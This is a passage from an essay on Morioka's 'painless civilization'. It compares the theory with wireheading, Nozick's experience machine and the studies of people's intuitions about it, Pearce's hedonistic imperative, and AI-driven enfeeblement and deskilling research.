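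Morioka replied that the fighting self is a passage rather than a substance, and that one can grasp a passage as something definite even though it is hollow. He conceded that the fighter may depend on the painless civilization, but compared the fighter to a sprout, which feeds on the soil and pushes it aside as it grows. The comparison answers the worry about dependence well, since people often learn to criticize a society from within it. But it doesn't help anyone tell their true self from an old self-image, which was the more practical difficulty.

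Yoshimoto also argues that the inner struggle can never end, because the desire of the body is part of being alive. Even if people calmed the painless stream, each of them would still be inclined to avoid pain. Morioka did not answer this in 2005, but he had already conceded a similar point in his chapter on love, where he writes that the wish to set conditions "will never completely disappear" and that partners can only keep moving it to the edge of their relationship. If the same is true of society, people can hope at most for institutions that encourage the desire of the body less.

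Yoshimoto concludes that the book works better as a guide for individuals than as a theory of civilization. Morioka agreed that he had left the outer struggle abstract and said someone else would have to write about it. This is a large concession, because a person can decline a screening test after reading a guide to life but would need a convincing theory of civilization before taking the test away from others.

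### Can anyone test the theory?

While discussing the true self, Yoshimoto remarks that his suggestion is incompatible with Morioka's theory, under which it would count as an attack by the painless civilization. In the third chapter, Morioka does treat several reasonable objections as such attacks, including that resistance brings no benefit, that critics of comfort are fond of it themselves, and that rebels hurt the people around them. Any of these may be true. The mother who begs her child to come back may want her own peace of mind, but she may also be right that the child is ruining their own life.

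Morioka welcomed his actual critics' objections instead of defending himself like this. He admitted that he couldn't answer some of them and asked for more. So he doesn't treat every objection as an attack, but he gives readers no rule for identifying the ones that are.

Some of his claims could be tested. If moving stories make people less likely to love unconditionally, people who watch a lot of them should be quicker to leave a partner who falls ill. If therapy merely adapts people to their circumstances, patients should leave bad jobs less often than similar people who had no therapy. And if self-injury is a revolt against comfort, it should be more common among people who live comfortably than among those in hardship.

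Morioka would have to say beforehand which results would count against his view. Otherwise he could attribute a fall in self-injury to numbness, just as he could attribute Jo Cameron's calm to it.

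## How does it differ from wireheading, the experience machine and enfeeblement?

Other writers had already imagined people who lose something important because they have all the pleasure they want or leave everything to machines, so Morioka may only have given an old fear a new name. Neither his first chapter nor *Human Dignity and the Manipulation of the Sense of Happiness* (2012), his paper on imaginary happiness drugs, mentions wireheading or the experience machine, so any comparison has to be based on the content of each text.

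### Wireheading

A wirehead gets reward by acting directly on the brain's reward mechanism instead of on the world. The idea goes back to 1954, when the psychologists James Olds and Peter Milner reported on fifteen rats that could press a lever to send a weak electric current through electrodes in their brains. The four with electrodes in the septal area, deep in the front of the brain, pressed for at least three-quarters of the time the current was available. One of them pressed more than 7,500 times in twelve hours. When Olds and Milner switched off the current, the rats largely stopped pressing.

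The pressing shows that the rats wanted more, but not that they were in bliss. The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson later separated "wanting" a reward from "liking" it. Rats, like human babies, lick their lips when they taste sugar, and researchers use this as a sign of liking. In 1989 Berridge, Robinson and Isabel Venier destroyed most of the dopamine supply in some rats' brains. These rats no longer ate on their own, but they still licked their lips when the researchers put sugar solution in their mouths. Robinson and Berridge explain addiction as the opposite case, in which drugs keep increasing the wanting while the pleasure stays the same or shrinks.

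Something similar can happen to people. *Compulsive Thalamic Self-Stimulation* (1986), by Russell Portenoy and colleagues, describes a woman with a brain electrode implanted to relieve chronic pain. It also produced erotic sensations, and at her worst she stimulated herself all day, neglecting her family and her hygiene. Sometimes she begged her relatives to keep the device from her, then demanded it back.

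She resembles the addicts in Morioka's first chapter, who pursue something that doesn't make them happy while suspecting that something is wrong. He sees the same pattern in people who go from one lover or kind of therapy to the next, getting a brief release each time without changing. Research on wanting and liking shows that a person can crave something they barely enjoy, which explains the pattern without a hidden "power of life".

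Morioka calls the inhabitants of a completed painless civilization "desire satisfaction machines" and predicts that everything they do will be a game of pleasure. Despite the name, they differ from Olds and Milner's rats because their games are varied and some are hard work. People race go-karts on tracks where nobody can crash, have affairs that depend on everyone staying married, and endure hardship for the joy of winning. Anyone who visited a wirehead would see at once that something was wrong, but they might not notice anything wrong with a citizen of a painless civilization, who could have a good career and be training for a marathon.

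Wireheading also differs from painless civilization in that it satisfies only the wish for pleasure, which is one of the five aspects of the desire of the body. People who also want to keep what they have, get more of it and control how their lives turn out can't spend all day pressing a switch. The woman with the electrode was wrecking the kind of settled life that the desire of the body leads people to protect, so people in a painless civilization would probably want to cure her.

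### A switch for happiness

Morioka comes closest to wireheading in the 2012 paper, where he imagines a perfect happiness drug that has no side effects and lasts a couple of days. In his example, a runaway car kills a small child in front of a parent, and the ambulance crew give the parent the drug. The parent smiles and tells the crew how happy they feel. Morioka thinks this parent has lost the "freedom to feel unhappiness", and with it their dignity.

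He then replaces the drug with a device in the brain that the user can switch on and off. When it is on, the user feels so happy that they never want to turn it off. They have a "formal freedom" to stop but no "substantive freedom", and Morioka calls any such arrangement an "addictive system". Until the system is perfect, people sometimes want to escape but can't find a way, as with many smokers, and after that the idea of escape no longer occurs to them.

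This argument is about being dominated by a feeling, whereas the argument of *Painless Civilization* is about losing the chance to become someone new. This argument also leads Morioka to more lenient conclusions. He accepts drugs that lift people out of despair, even if those people can never stop taking them, because they can then explore their lives. He is also inclined to let people choose a life of drug-induced happiness, since they have a right to do foolish things that harm nobody else.

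I doubt that freedom is what

 the bereaved parent lacks. Without the drug, the parent could not choose to feel happy either. What seems wrong is that happiness doesn't fit the death of a child. The President's Council on Bioethics, whose report prompted Morioka's paper, wanted people to feel "joy at joyous events and sadness at sad ones". That is a good reason to refuse the drug, but it has nothing to do with rebirth. The parent's grief would be fitting even if it never changed them.

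### The experience machine

Robert Nozick, an American philosopher, also cared about whether feelings fit the facts. In *The Experience Machine* (1974), he imagines a device that gives people any experience they like while they float in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains. In the tank, they believe they are really writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick expected most people to refuse to plug in for life. He argued that people want to do things as well as experience doing them, to be a certain sort of person, and to have contact with a reality deeper than anything people can construct.

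Nozick's target was hedonism, which Crisp defines in *Hedonism, the Experience Machine, and Virtual Reality* as the view that only pleasure is good for any being, and that it is good only because it is pleasant. If hedonism is true, the most pleasant life is the best one, even if it is spent in a tank.

Nozick objects to losing contact with reality, while Morioka objects to losing the chance of transformation. People in a painless civilization could write real novels and have real friends, and still never meet anything that broke up their framework. Someone could also be transformed in the experience machine. Nozick's 1989 version has an optional random device, so a user could run into an unforeseen disaster, despair, and emerge as someone new. Nozick also allowed that a temporary spell on the machine might change a person in ways that helped them afterwards. Morioka's definition of the joy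 of life doesn't clearly exclude such a transformation, as long as no programmer was steering the user towards a particular set of values.

The difference is clearest in Nozick's "transformation machine", which turns people into whoever they want to be. Nozick found it disturbing because it lives people's lives for them. Morioka would have a further reason to reject it, because people can't choose in advance to become someone they haven't foreseen.

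They are most alike in their distrust of worlds that people have made. Morioka's nature park is one such world. He also told his Turkish interviewers that people increasingly buy entertainment full of joy and tears, and might lose the true emotions that could free them. *Re-Examining Nozick's Experience Machine in View of Emerging AI Companions* raises a similar worry about instant gratification, and contrasts it with other ways of dealing with hardship that can be more fulfilling in the long run.

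### What people say about the machine

Most people refuse Nozick's original offer. *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (Rowland, 2017) reports that only 16% of the 79 people the philosopher Dan Weijers asked would plug in. But those who refuse may just be attached to the lives they have. To test this, Felipe De Brigard reversed the question in 2010. He asked students to imagine learning that they had been living in a machine and being offered the chance to leave.

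The Chronicle of Higher Education reported that 54% of students in De Brigard's study chose reality when they knew nothing about their real lives. The share was 13% among those told they would wake up in a maximum-security prison, and 50% among those told they would wake up as a multimillionaire artist in Monaco. Weijers (2018) points out in *Experience Machine Experiments* that De Brigard gave each version to just 24 students, but a 2018 replication confirmed the main finding, according to *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, FORRT's record of attempts to repeat the study.

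Weijers then tested whether relationships affect the choice. Of 140 Americans, 42% thought it best for themselves to accept a permanent place in a machine. In the version he gave another 101 people, their family and friends had already entered machines of their own, and 68% would accept. So some who refuse Nozick's offer may be thinking less about reality than about the people they would leave behind.

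Whether people accept artificial pleasure also depends on how it is produced. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* describes a study by Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven in which 29% of people accepted the machine but 53% accepted an "experience pill". The pill changes how people feel but not how they perceive the world, so it resembles Morioka's happiness drug much more closely than Nozick's tank does.

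None of this shows that people care only about pleasure. Rowland asked 81 people to advise a stranger who had spent half his life in a machine and would be equally happy inside or outside it. Seventy-three of them recommended the real life. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the result is badly flawed because participants couldn't answer that the two lives were equally good. But Rowland also asked people to explain their choice, and only one of the 73 said it made no difference which life the stranger chose. In a similar scenario by Weijers, where the machine life was much more enjoyable, 54.5% recommended the machine. The most likely explanation, which Rowland gives, is that many people value reality but will give it up for enough pleasure.

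If people prefer whichever life they already have, as these studies suggest, that fits Morioka's claim that the desire of the body makes them do so. But the same bias may lead his readers to reject a painless civilization merely because it is unfamiliar. A fairer test would follow Rowland and offer people two real lives with equal pleasure, only one of which includes a collapse and a rebirth. Many people would probably choose the life without them.

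De Brigard maintains his earlier view about reality in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), where he points to people who find meaning in virtual worlds such as Second Life. Morioka could agree and still ask whether anything in Second Life ever changes these people.

### Why not live pleasantly?

People often ask Morioka what is wrong with a pleasant and painless life. He answers that it might be all right in the short term, but society will probably become more and more painless until people find it very hard to escape "drowning in the sea of sugar". He asks them to imagine what kind of society they would like to live in.

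A hedonist would judge the painless civilization by how people feel in it. If it makes them uneasy, their unease counts against it. But Morioka expects complete anaesthesia to end the unease, so a hedonist would have a reason to make the anaesthesia complete.

Morioka could try to argue on the hedonist's own terms that the joy of life is presumably very pleasant, so people who never have it miss out on that pleasure. But a hedonist would also count the pain of crises that don't lead to this joy, and those are probably the majority.

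His point about escape is better. Hedonists might be wrong, and a society that can't restore what it has removed can't correct its mistake. So even someone fairly confident that only pleasure matters should hesitate before an irreversible step. This is a reason to keep other ways of living available, but it doesn't show that the pleasant life is bad.

The British philosopher David Pearce has gone furthest in the other direction. In *The Hedonistic Imperative*, which he put online in 1995, he argues that people should use biotechnology to abolish suffering in all sentient life. He proposes "gradients" of well-being, in which everyone's normal mood would be far higher than it is now but would still rise and fall with events. Bad news would make people less happy, and the drop would prompt them to act, as pain does today. He doesn't want everyone to become a wirehead, because people who felt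 the same bliss whatever happened would have no reason to do anything.

Pearce argues that this would make people more active. Naturally cheerful people tend to be well motivated, while depressed people may struggle to get out of bed. He also expects happier people to find more things worth doing, so they would be less likely to get stuck in a rut.

Pearce's proposal is harder for Morioka to answer than wireheading, because it would let people change without suffering. They could leave a dull job, discover abilities they never suspected and be delighted with who they had become. By Morioka's definition this would not be the joy of life, but it isn't clear why they should mind. In 2005 Morioka criticized "so-called post-humanists" who see no serious ethical problem in manipulating embryos, but that dispute is about how parents select their children and doesn't settle whether adults need anguish.

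He could reply that a small drop in mood leads people to make only small changes. The employee in his example gave up his old self after everything he tried had failed, and a man who was never worse than fairly happy might have stayed in the job for ever. This is plausible for some people, though good events can change people too. The bereaved parent is a more serious problem for Pearce, because feeling only somewhat less cheerful than usual would not fit the death of a child. A hedonist can accept this mismatch, but most people would find it hard to.

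### Enfeeblement

Some AI risk researchers fear that people will become incapable, whether or not they enjoy themselves. Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika call this "enfeeblement" in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022). In their scenario, people hand more and more important tasks to machines and forget how to do them, until humanity can no longer govern itself. Hendrycks and Mazeika compare the result to the film *WALL-E*, where robots look after people who hardly leave their floating chairs.

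Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a related danger in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies and states have served people's interests partly because they needed people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI fills these roles instead, governments and companies will have less reason to care what people want. Votes and purchases will also count for less, and people may lose their influence even if no AI system seizes power.

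There is already some evidence of skill loss. Budzyń, Romańczyk, Kitala and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres where doctors had begun using AI to spot growths in the bowel. They compared 1,443 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The researchers did not assign doctors to use AI at random, so something else that changed at the same time may explain the fall.

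*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomized experiment with 52 programmers who were learning an unfamiliar software library. Those who could use an AI assistant scored 50% on a test afterwards, against 67% for those without one, and did not finish significantly faster. Those without AI ran into more errors and had to work out what was wrong. This looks like a small case of Morioka's preventive pain elimination, because the assistant spared people a frustration that would have taught them something. But they missed out on competence rather than the joy of life, since Morioka would class the satisfaction of fixing a bug as a mere sense of achievement.

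Like the painless stream, gradual disempowerment can result from many choices that each seem sensible, without anyone intending harm. Morioka's "voluntary subordination" also resembles enfeeblement, since livestock that are fed no longer use their ability to find food. But *Gradual Disempowerment* describes institutions that stop serving people's desires, while Morioka's theory is about institutions serving those desires too well.

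People can therefore lose skill or power without losing the joy of life. A doctor who found he could no longer do his job unaided might despair, leave medicine and be reborn in Morioka's sense. If AI put millions of people out of work, there would be more unsought suffering and presumably more joy of this kind, though that is no reason to welcome mass unemployment. The joy can also disappear while skill and control remain. The engineers who hold back the rivers in a painless civilization are very good at their work, and Morioka's complaint is that people control too much.

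The remedies also differ. A hospital worried about its doctors' skills could have them do some colonoscopies without AI. On Morioka's view, this would be another safe, chosen hardship inside a controlled system, so the doctors could recover their skill without coming any closer to the joy of life.
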